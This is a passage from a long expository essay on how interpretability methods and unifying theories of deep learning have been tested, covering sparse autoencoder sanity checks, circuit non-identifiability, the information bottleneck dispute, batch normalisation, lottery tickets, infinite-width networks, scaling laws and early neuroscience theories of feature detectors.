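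One analysis, Granger causality, produced both a false positive and a false negative. It tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip holds the results of its arithmetic. But it also found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and when the chip was running the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

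A method that searched for a few underlying patterns in the activity of all the transistors did find the clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip executes an instruction.

### Was it a fair test?

Neuroscientists disagreed about the study. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that some people in an early audience accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", because brains vary from moment to moment, have backup circuits, and rewire themselves as they learn. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the paper had put into words what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

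The differences Sejnowski points out between brains and chips are real, but most of them make brains harder to study. Backup circuits make lesions harder to interpret, just as self-repair does in language models. The chip has one kind of transistor, behaves the same way every time, and allows any experiment one can think of. A method that fails on the chip might still work on brains, but its users need to explain why it would.

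A better objection is that Jonas and Kording used the wrong experiments. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* instead describes setting the inputs of a single transistor and watching its output, then doing the same for a handful of transistors, and then for a small circuit. A one-bit adder given all four pairs of inputs would output 0, 1, 1 and 2, which would immediately rule out most wrong guesses about the circuit. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that lesions would have meant more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, and that they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip contained them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to the lack of a prior theory about which structures do which jobs, rather than a lack of data.

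So experiments could reveal how the chip works, but these experiments, run without a hypothesis to test, did not. Researchers who study neural networks are in a better position than neuroscientists because they can set any activation they like and find out beforehand whether a method works.

### Known answers and random models

One way to test an interpretability method is to try it on a network built so that its workings are known. Tracr, a tool that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so anyone can check whether the method recovers the program. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that passes this test may still fail on a trained model, but there is little reason to trust a method on trained models if it fails here.

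In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data in the same way. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers made up 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. Then they trained four leading autoencoder designs on these activations, giving each one a dictionary with the correct number of features.

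When all features were equally common, an autoencoder design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (one found 3 out of 3,200), although they reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Yet all four reproduced about 71% of the variation. Good reconstruction is therefore not a severe test of whether an autoencoder has found the right features.

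Nobody has the correct answers for a real model, but researchers can run the method on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature the autoencoders found by having a language model describe it from texts that activated it, then use the description to judge which highlighted words had really activated it. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. When they replaced each word's usual representation with fresh noise, scores fell to roughly chance, so the scoring method can detect a complete lack of structure.

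The features found in random networks are real, but they may come from structure in the text that the network simply passes on. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. Readability alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a concept. The evidence is better if the feature responds to many different words for the same thing. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found that features from a trained model had little in common with those from its randomised copy, and more in common with those that a different autoencoder found in the same trained model.

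Korznikov and colleagues ran a related check on trained models by freezing parts of the autoencoder at random values. Their baselines scored about as well as ordinary autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for readability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's behaviour. But one baseline was only partly random, because it let each feature direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction at that limit can still have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with something it has learned, so a good score for this baseline partly reflects real learning.

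The idea of scrambling the weights came from work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones and found that some popular kinds of map barely changed. Those maps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which are in the picture whether or not the classifier has learned anything. Other kinds of map did change, so the check separated better methods from worse ones. Hu and colleagues cite the result as an example of compelling structure that is only weakly connected to the model's computation.

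### Several explanations that all pass

A method can pass these controls and still leave more than one explanation standing. Consider a tiny network that computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has four hidden units:

- a = x + y
- b = max(0, x + y − 1)
- p = max(0, x − y)
- q = max(0, y − x)

The network adds up a − 2b + p + q and answers "true" if the total is above 0.5.

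| x | y | a − 2b | p + q | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | True |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | True |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

One researcher removes p and q, finds that every answer is still right, and concludes that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". Another removes a and b, also gets every answer right, and concludes that it checks for "x without y, or y without x". Neither test could have revealed that the network computes the answer twice and outputs "true" if either copy is true. Showing this requires intervening on both pairs at once. If a and b take their values from the input (1, 0) while p and q take theirs from (0, 0), the total is 1 and the answer is "true". The reverse combination also gives "true".

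The problem is worse in trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or. They searched every possible circuit inside it and found 85 that gave perfect answers by themselves. On average, each could be read as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways, because the dividing line between "off" and "on" can often be drawn in more than one place among a unit's activations. In the example above, unit a takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it means "at least one" if the line is between 0 and 1, and "both" if the line is between 1 and 2.

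Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network where it might be running. They tested each place with an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm requires. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether. The number of explanations grew enormously with wider layers. It fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, but didn't clearly fall further beyond four tasks. This gives some hope for large models, which learn a great many tasks, but nobody has shown that the problem goes away.

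The choice of test can make a hypothesis even harder to refute. Interchange interventions often use a map that first rewrites the activations in new coordinates, so that each of the algorithm's variables has its own coordinates. Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, given a few assumptions. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer's activations can be set to produce any output, and that the network has enough units to hold the algorithm's variables. The match is possible because a flexible map can compute whatever the algorithm needs from a layer that still contains the whole input, then set the activations to produce the required answer. The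 researcher then credits the network with computation that the map did.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that one can be found from limited data, but in practice finding one was often easy. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". A flexible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly to a model with 410 million weights, both before training and throughout it, although the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. On another task, though, one of three algorithms never scored much above 50% even with a flexible map, apparently because the map was too small.

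One response is to stop asking for a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough if it allows people to predict and control the network. Another is to make more modest claims. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out which claims about a mechanism a finite number of experiments can establish. Let D be the average evidence per trial, under the best choice of experiments, that separates the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. To keep the risk of a false claim below α, an experimenter needs on average at least

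$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

trials. If D is zero, no number is enough. For example, He and colleagues built two small networks with identical inputs and outputs, one with feedback loops and one without. Watching their behaviour gives no evidence about which is which. Recording a single internal unit gives about 0.18 per trial, and since log(20) is about 3, some 17 trials produce odds of 20 to 1.

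In seven language models of up to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues established 220 of the 223 claims they tested, nearly all with about as much effort as they had predicted. Most were claims such as "some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer", which can be true even if several such sets, or circuits, exist. A claim that the model uses one particular circuit and no other is much harder to establish.

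### When the tools find nothing

Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers who use flexible maps can find algorithms in networks that have learned nothing. If researchers use linear maps to avoid this error, they will miss anything a network stores non-linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some things that way.

Mayo applies the same standard to both errors, so failing to find an effect is evidence that it is absent only if the test would probably have found it. Suppose an autoencoder recovers 8% of a model's features, as three of the designs did on the uneven artificial data. It has a 92% chance of missing a feature that exists, and at most a 100% chance of finding nothing if the feature doesn't exist. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most about 1.1, so finding nothing is very weak evidence that the feature is absent. For an autoencoder that recovers 99.9% of the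 features, the ratio can be as high as 1,000.

So "our tools cannot detect it yet" is sometimes a good reply. Someone who believes that a model has features for rare concepts can point out that autoencoders missed rare features that Korznikov and colleagues had planted. A clearer case is a network that He and colleagues describe, which has five noisy units, two of them hidden from the experimenter. Recordings of the other three depend only on the product of the hidden units' reliabilities, so they cannot distinguish a pair with reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 from a pair with 0.5 and 0.64. This limit is proven mathematically, and so is the fact that setting one of the hidden units directly tells the two pairs apart.

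Blaming the tool for a negative result becomes an evasion when nobody has shown that the tool misses this kind of structure, or described a tool that would find it. Citing the microprocessor study is not enough by itself to justify this defence of the idea that deep learning is a search for programs. The study shows that some methods miss the workings of a machine built from adders and registers. It gives no reason to think that a language model contains anything similar, and the methods would have found just as little in a model that didn't. It is also a bad sign if a proponent accepts a tool's positive results but blames the tool for the negative ones.

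Suppose someone claims that a language model sorts lists with a particular algorithm, but linear methods find no trace of it. The proponent suggests that the model stores the intermediate steps non-linearly. To support this, they could build a small network that runs the algorithm this way and show that linear methods miss it there too. They would then need a more flexible method that finds the algorithm in this network but not in random networks or ones built to sort differently. If that method also finds nothing in the language model, they can no longer attribute the negative result to the limits of linear methods.

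## Which unifying theories of deep learning helped, and which misled?

In 2017 many researchers thought a theory called the information bottleneck might explain why deep learning works. Its most striking evidence turned out to depend on the method used to measure information. Four other broad ideas, about batch normalisation, lottery tickets, infinitely wide networks and scale, also had problems or left something important unexplained, but most gave engineers methods they still use.

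### The information bottleneck

The theory is about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write X for a network's input and T for the activations of one of its layers. Then

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T)$$

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the input, in bits, and H(X | T) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, H(X) is 12 bits. If the layer responds differently to every input, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is also 12 bits. If the layer records only which of two equally common labels applies, 2,048 inputs remain possible. The remaining uncertainty is 11 bits, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

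In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek used this quantity to define a good summary. The best summary T of an input X, for someone who wants to predict Y, minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where β sets how much prediction matters compared with brevity. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that the layers of a deep network produce summaries of this kind.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for the process in a tiny network that narrowed from 12 units to 2. It learned to give each of 4,096 binary patterns one of two labels. Its units used the tanh function, which flattens at −1 and 1. To measure information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical. Training began with a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about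 the label. During the much longer compression phase that followed, the layers lost information about the input while performance on new data improved. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that compression was the reason deep networks generalise, and that it came from the randomness of training on small batches.

People liked the theory because it applied to any network, had a precise formula for the ideal, and matched the intuition that learning a concept means ignoring irrelevant details. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, thought it might answer "a really major puzzle". Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv had by then seen the two phases in a network with 330,000 connections trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Tishby was "completely convinced" that they were general. He called deep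 networks "provably optimal universal learning machines" in the abstract of his talk *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*.

He also drew a risky prediction from the theory. He told Quanta Magazine that networks suit problems where detail can be discarded, such as recognising faces, but do poorly on logical problems where a small change alters the whole answer. This prediction now looks wrong, because language models have since learned to write working code and prove theorems.

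### Changing the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, took the original code and replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU was by then more common in practice. With ReLU, the hidden layers' information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression phase, and the network still generalised well. The same difference between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks trained on MNIST, and with two other ways of estimating information.

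They explained the difference with a single unit. In a simplified version, the unit multiplies each of four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, by a weight. Its output falls into one of 30 bins between −1 and 1 for tanh, or one of 100 bins between 0 and 10 for ReLU.

| Weight | Measured information, tanh | Measured information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
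| 5 | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

Weights tend to grow during training, so the rows of the table, from top to bottom, can be read as successive stages of training. With tanh, the measured information rises and then falls, because a large weight pushes the outputs for 1 and 2 into the same top bin. Those outputs are still different numbers, about 0.99991 and 0.999999996, and the true information is 2 bits in all three rows. The apparent compression comes from the bins, which are not part of the network.

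Saxe and colleagues then tested whether compression was related to generalisation. They studied networks with no activation function, for which they could calculate the information exactly after assuming a fixed amount of noise. One of these generalised well and another overfitted badly, but neither compressed. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data did compress, but it also overfitted. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, notes that the tanh network also compresses when trained on 85% of the data. So a network can generalise well or badly whether or not it compresses.

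The claim about randomness failed too. Full-batch gradient descent has no randomness, yet tanh networks trained that way compressed about as much.

Part of the original intuition survived. When Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones, its information about the useless inputs eventually fell. But this happened while the network was still learning from the useful inputs, and its total information about the input kept rising.

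### What had the bins been measuring?

The theory's proposers replied in public while the paper by Saxe and colleagues was under review. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, the proposers claimed to falsify the submission altogether, accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information, and offered a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried further estimators and still didn't find both phases, but another group did, using a new estimator.

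The dispute was hard to settle because mutual information is nearly meaningless in an ordinary network. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that a network without internal noise turns each input into one exact set of activations. If its activation function, like tanh, never maps two values to one, different inputs almost always produce different activations. The true mutual information is then infinite for continuous inputs and stays at its maximum for a finite dataset. For the 4,096 patterns, it is 12 bits throughout training, so nothing can be compressed. The measured curves did flatten out at this value when the bins were fine enough.

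Goldfeld and colleagues made the quantity meaningful by adding a little random noise to every hidden unit, during both training and use. Small amounts barely affected performance. The networks made about 50 mistakes on MNIST's validation images with or without noise. Information sometimes fell in the noisy networks, because activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together until the noise made them hard to tell apart. The binning in the earlier experiments had detected the same clustering. The theory therefore helped to uncover a real effect, but it is less clear that clustering by class helps networks generalise. In the grokking experiments by Han, Adilova and colleagues, discouraging a closely related form of clustering did not delay generalisation.

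Lorenzen and colleagues also avoided estimation, by training networks whose activations could take at most 256 values, which let them calculate the information exactly. On the original task, averaged over 50 runs, the output layer compressed whichever activation function they used. The last hidden layer of the tanh network also compressed, but its other hidden layers and all those of the ReLU network did not. Binning alone therefore doesn't explain the original result, but Saxe and colleagues were right that the result isn't general.

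Their MNIST experiments may be more damaging to the theory. A ReLU network showed slight compression only when a layer of two units forced it, and that network reached about 90% accuracy. Wider networks lost almost no information in their hidden layers and exceeded 95%.

### The theory's defenders

Lorenzen and colleagues, following a 2020 review, list 21 studies that looked for the compression phase. Six found it, six did not, and nine had mixed results. One of the six that did not find it was a study of infinitely wide networks by Shwartz-Ziv himself and Alex Alemi. That manuscript is part of Shwartz-Ziv's dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

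Some defenders rightly objected to averaging over runs. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the bins to the activations and found that ReLU networks compressed from some random starting points and not from others, a difference hidden by averaging 50 runs. Several other activation functions that don't flatten out at both ends also produced compression. So the activation function alone doesn't determine whether a network compresses, but these results don't show that compression is why networks generalise.

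Other defences changed the theory. *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (2023) adds an auxiliary function so that the theory covers both networks that compress and those that don't. This looks like what Lakatos called degeneration, since the theory no longer predicts whether a network will compress.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, redefined the quantity in terms of synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination. In exclusive-or, you can't learn anything about the answer from either input alone. Their measure showed compression for all five activation functions they tried, while the standard one showed it only for tanh. They also made a new prediction, that networks with more synergy would generalise better, and found some support for it. In image networks of eight depths, from 20 to 110 layers,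 a related measure of synergy had a correlation of −0.79 with the gap between training and test performance. But their measure describes the network as a whole, so it no longer implies anything about what each hidden layer forgets, and they still estimate it with bins.

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) softly binned language models' activations by assigning them to randomly chosen directions, then measured how well the current token predicted the direction. In OLMo2 models with 7 and 32 billion weights, information about both the input and the output rose early in training, and information about the input then slowly fell. The model with 1 billion weights showed only the early rise. Across 47 finished models, the ratio of output information to input information correlated at 0.52 with scores on six benchmarks.

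The fall in input information has a simple alternative explanation. If a model learns to represent "bank" differently in texts about rivers and texts about money, the token alone predicts the activations less well, so the measured information falls even though the model has discarded nothing. Conklin and colleagues found that better models devote a smaller share of their information to single tokens and a larger share to nearby context. The measure also fell when they considered up to four tokens, but their texts ran to 512 tokens, so longer context could still explain the fall. An experiment that prevented the second phase and checked whether performance suffered would provide much stronger evidence.

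Other recent papers are cautious. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that even late layers hold very rich information, and that the residual stream tends to work against compression. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites studies on both sides, including one that found compression in ReLU networks when a task mixed relevant and irrelevant information. Simon and colleagues expect some account of learning as compression to prove right, but think the open problem is how training produces compression. The theory also led to practical methods, such as the variational information bottleneck, which adds noise to a network and trains it to limit how much information it keeps about the input. The noise makes that information finite, and compression is part of the training goal, so the original objections don't apply.

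### Batch normalisation

The story of batch normalisation is the reverse, because the method worked and the explanation didn't. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015. For each unit, it takes the activations a across the current batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation s. It then applies a scale γ and a shift b that the network learns:

$$a' = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{s} + b$$

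Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalization reduced "internal covariate shift". Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which keep changing as those layers learn. Keeping the mean and spread of these outputs steady should make it easier for each layer to learn. With batch normalization, one image classifier reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. The explanation was intuitive enough that textbooks and courses repeated it.

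In 2018 Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation directly in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They added random noise after the normalising layers and changed its mean and spread at every step, which restored the instability that normalisation was supposed to remove. The noisy network's activations were less stable than those of a network with no normalisation, yet it trained better than that network and almost as well as one with ordinary normalisation. They also measured how much updating earlier layers changed a later layer's gradient, and found that normalisation often didn't reduce this change.

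Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that the slope at one point still predicts how the loss changes further along. This explanation has more support but is also incomplete. Cohen and colleagues later found that the curvature of the loss during training depends partly on the step size, so smoothness doesn't depend only on the network's design.

Another part of the explanation follows from the formula. Doubling all the weights that feed a normalised unit doubles a, μ and s together, so the output stays the same. Because the loss does not change when the weights w are lengthened, its slope g has no component along them. A step of size η therefore always makes them longer:

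$$\lVert w - \eta g\rVert^2 = \lVert w\rVert^2 + \eta^2 \lVert g\rVert^2$$

Weights that are twice as long have half the slope, so the same step size changes them by a quarter as much relative to their length. If the steps are too large, the weights grow and later steps become relatively smaller, which partly corrects the problem. Simon and colleagues describe this as one case of a general pattern, in which a symmetry of the network implies a quantity that stays constant under idealised smooth training but drifts slightly in practice.

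Most language models now use related methods that normalise across the units at each position in a text rather than across the batch. In 2025 Jiachen Zhu and colleagues replaced the normalisation layers in several transformers with a simple tanh-like function and got similar or better performance. So normalisation is not essential, and engineers who use it have little need for the original explanation.

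### Lottery tickets

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2018. Engineers had long known that they could remove most of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. But when they trained a network that was small from the start, it usually did worse. Frankle and Carbin suspected that its starting values were to blame, and they tested this as follows:

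1. Give a large network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest weights, for example the smallest 20%.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2.

After ten rounds of pruning, about 11% of the weights remain. In small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, subnetworks of roughly this size matched the full network's accuracy when trained alone from their original starting values. When Frankle and Carbin gave the same connections new random starting values, the subnetworks learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy. They called the successful subnetworks "winning tickets".

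"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" also made the broader conjecture that large networks train well because they contain more possible subnetworks, and so are more likely to include a "winning ticket" that trains well on its own. This conjecture made the idea popular because it offered a reason why overparameterised networks succeed, and suggested that people could save compute by training small networks if they learned to spot the winning tickets in advance.

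The original paper reported the first problem. In deeper networks, the procedure found winning tickets only when the training steps were smaller than usual or started small and gradually increased. Other groups then reported that in larger networks trained in the standard way, the original starting values were no better than new random ones.

In 2019, Frankle, Carbin and two colleagues fixed the procedure by resetting the weights to the values they had between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training, instead of their starting values. With this change, called rewinding, they could remove 80% of the weights of ResNet-50, a large image network, and still match the full network's accuracy on ImageNet.

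In Lakatos's terms the repair was progressive, because it led to a new finding about when rewinding works. Suppose we train two copies of a network from the same point, on the same data in different orders. If every mixture of their final weights has low error, the network was already stable at that point. In 2020 the same researchers found that subnetworks reached full accuracy only if they were stable in this sense. Small networks were stable from the start, while large ones became stable early in training.

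But the repair also gave up much of the original claim, which was that a winning ticket succeeds because of a lucky draw of starting values. In large networks the important values emerge only after some training on the data, so a lucky draw no longer explains why these networks learn. The hypothesis has also mostly failed to reduce the compute needed for training, because finding a ticket requires training the full network, usually several times. People who shrink large language models usually start from the fully trained model. The hypothesis's main legacy is the study of what gets determined very early in training.

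### Infinitely wide networks

Researchers studying very wide networks had an exact theorem, which made it easier to see where their theory stopped applying. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that, as the layers of a suitably scaled network become infinitely wide, training becomes a problem that mathematicians can solve. The key quantity is the neural tangent kernel,

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

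where f is the network's output and θ₀ its starting weights. It measures how far a small training step on input x′ would also change the output for x. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays fixed throughout training. For small training steps and squared errors, it therefore determines the final network's predictions for every input.

This theory was attractive because people could finally calculate how a network would generalise. Simon and colleagues report accurate predictions of average test error in this setting and an explanation of why networks tend to learn simple functions. The theory also reproduced some puzzling behaviour of real networks, including power-law scaling.

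The fault follows from how the output is scaled. Suppose the output is the sum of n hidden activations divided by √n, and training has to raise it by 1. If every unit contributes equally, each activation must change by 1/√n. With 10,000 units that change is 0.01, and with infinitely many it is zero, so the output changes but the hidden activations don't. The network therefore learns no new features. Because learning useful features is one of the main strengths of deep networks, the theory tends to overestimate how much data real networks need.

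Dividing by n instead of √n forces each activation to change by 1, however wide the network is. Researchers call networks that hardly change inside "lazy" and the others "rich". Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the smaller network's three units.

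Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the consequences for other training settings. They wrote the step size as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot (\text{width})^{c}$$

and asked which exponents c, for each kind of layer, keep training stable and useful as width grows. Every acceptable choice led to either lazy or rich behaviour. The choice that lets all layers learn features is called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

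μP has an unusually practical benefit. With ordinary scaling, the best step size falls as a transformer gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. With μP it stays nearly constant, so they can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than OpenAI's published model of that size, and the tuning cost only 7% as much as training it once.

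The tangent kernel is now mainly a solvable reference case, though Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is close to lazy. Researchers have extended μP to depth, but its theory describes only the infinite-width limit, so it still doesn't fully explain why settings transfer so well between networks of ordinary width.

Many theorists have moved to the broader belief that real networks roughly approximate infinitely large ones, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis. If it is right, using a finite network should save money but usually hurt performance. Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that one can't get any other way.

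### The scaling hypothesis

According to the scaling hypothesis, one can get increasingly general abilities from a suitable network by making it larger and training it on more data, without any fundamentally new ideas. The writer Gwern Branwen set out a strong version in 2020, in a widely read essay prompted by OpenAI's GPT-3. That model was over 100 times the size of its predecessor and could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Earlier the same year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as it grows. When data and training time are not the limiting factor, the loss for a model with N weights is roughly

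$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where N_c is a constant. Under this formula, ten times as many weights reduce the loss by about 16%, and halving it takes about 9,000 times as many. Others later revised how to divide a budget between weights and data, most famously with the Chinchilla formula, but the smooth curves remained.

The hypothesis implied that larger models would keep improving, which was a bold forecast because many researchers expected them to stop. They did keep improving, and in 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

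Yet the hypothesis leaves the mechanism almost entirely open. The curves would look the same whether a model searched for programs, memorised patterns or did something nobody has thought of. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations for the power laws: the geometry of the data, superposition, and tasks that consist of many skills, some much more common than others. No theory yet reliably predicts the exponents, which may also depend on the architecture and the training method.

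A low loss also doesn't guarantee a particular ability. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, which were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. GPT-3 models were close to useless at some arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion weights, and then improved abruptly. If abilities appear this suddenly, researchers can't tell from smooth loss curves when to expect them.

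In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
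| 95% | 60% |

A language model that steadily gets better at predicting individual tokens can seem to improve suddenly when it is scored only on whether the whole answer is correct. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement became much smoother. They also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

They were right about many of the published curves, but that doesn't make the abilities predictable. Someone who needs a correct sum gets no value from nine correct tokens out of ten, so the jump matters in practice. Forecasting it requires knowing beforehand how accuracy per token will improve on that task. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also reported that some abilities stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, even when measured with smoother scores. Sudden changes inside a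 model, such as the formation of induction heads, are a separate matter because they happen during the training of one model, not between models of different sizes.

The dispute has narrowed to which abilities researchers can forecast, and from what measurements. Since 2024, companies have put much more compute into reinforcement learning (training by reward) and into letting models reason at length before answering. The original curves for model size, data and compute don't directly cover either.

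### What each idea gave back, and when its fault was visible

| Idea | Main return | Test that exposed the fault or gap | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | Training methods that limit information, and attention to clustering | Change the activation function | Within a year |
| Internal covariate shift | A reason to try batch normalisation | Add noise after the normalising layers | After three years |
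| Lottery tickets | Better questions about early training | Try deeper networks with ordinary step sizes | In the original paper |
| Neural tangent kernel | Rules for carrying settings from small models to large ones | Check whether hidden activations change | Almost at once, from the mathematics |
| Scaling hypothesis | Forecasts of loss, and a strategy for building models | Try to predict a particular ability | Within about two years, and still in dispute |

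None of the first four tests needed a new technique or an enormous computer. Saxe and colleagues changed a few lines of the information bottleneck code, and the original experimenters could have done the same before publishing. Changing the number of bins would have been easier still. The delay mattered more than its length suggests, because researchers spent years studying whether a compression phase exists and put much less effort into testing whether preventing compression would do any harm.

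The false explanation of batch normalisation lasted longest, probably because it made little practical difference. Engineers could see that the method worked and didn't need to know why to build their next model. The explanation may have misled people who designed new normalising methods to keep activations steady, but it did almost no harm to users of the original method.

Of the theories that describe real networks poorly, infinite width was the most useful. Its assumptions were explicit enough that researchers could trace the missing feature learning to one factor, the scaling of the output, and change it. Nobody could do the same with the compression phase because its proposers and critics could not agree on whether they had measured it. The scaling hypothesis has led to far greater gains in money and capabilities than any of the others, but it did so by guiding what people built. People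 have learned very little from it about what the resulting models are doing inside.

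## What do bold theories of the brain show?

Neuroscientists have been trying to explain the brain with single ideas for much longer than anyone has tried to explain language models that way, so we know more about how their ideas turned out. The theory that dopamine signals errors in predicting reward ruled out specific responses in certain cells at certain moments. Experimenters have corrected it several times and learned something each time. The free energy principle rules out nothing by itself. Theories about feature detectors, mirror neurons and consciousness fall between these two in how much they rule out.

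### Feature detectors

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Spots of light had little effect on many of these cells, but a bar or edge at the right angle made them fire rapidly. To explain this, they later proposed a circuit in which a cell that prefers vertical bars gets its input from cells that each respond to a small spot, with the spots lying in a vertical row. Experimenters could check this local claim, and in 1995 Clay Reid and José-Manuel Alonso did so by recording from connected pairs of cells. The inputs mostly lined up as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed.

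In 1972, Horace Barlow used such findings to argue for a grand claim, which he called a neuron doctrine for perception. He proposed that what we perceive corresponds to the activity of a small number of high-level cells, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. He also proposed that faster firing means greater certainty that the cell's feature is present. If this is right, the brain shouldn't need to compare the firing of many broadly tuned cells to identify what is in front of it, and a drop in a cell's firing shouldn't signal some other feature.

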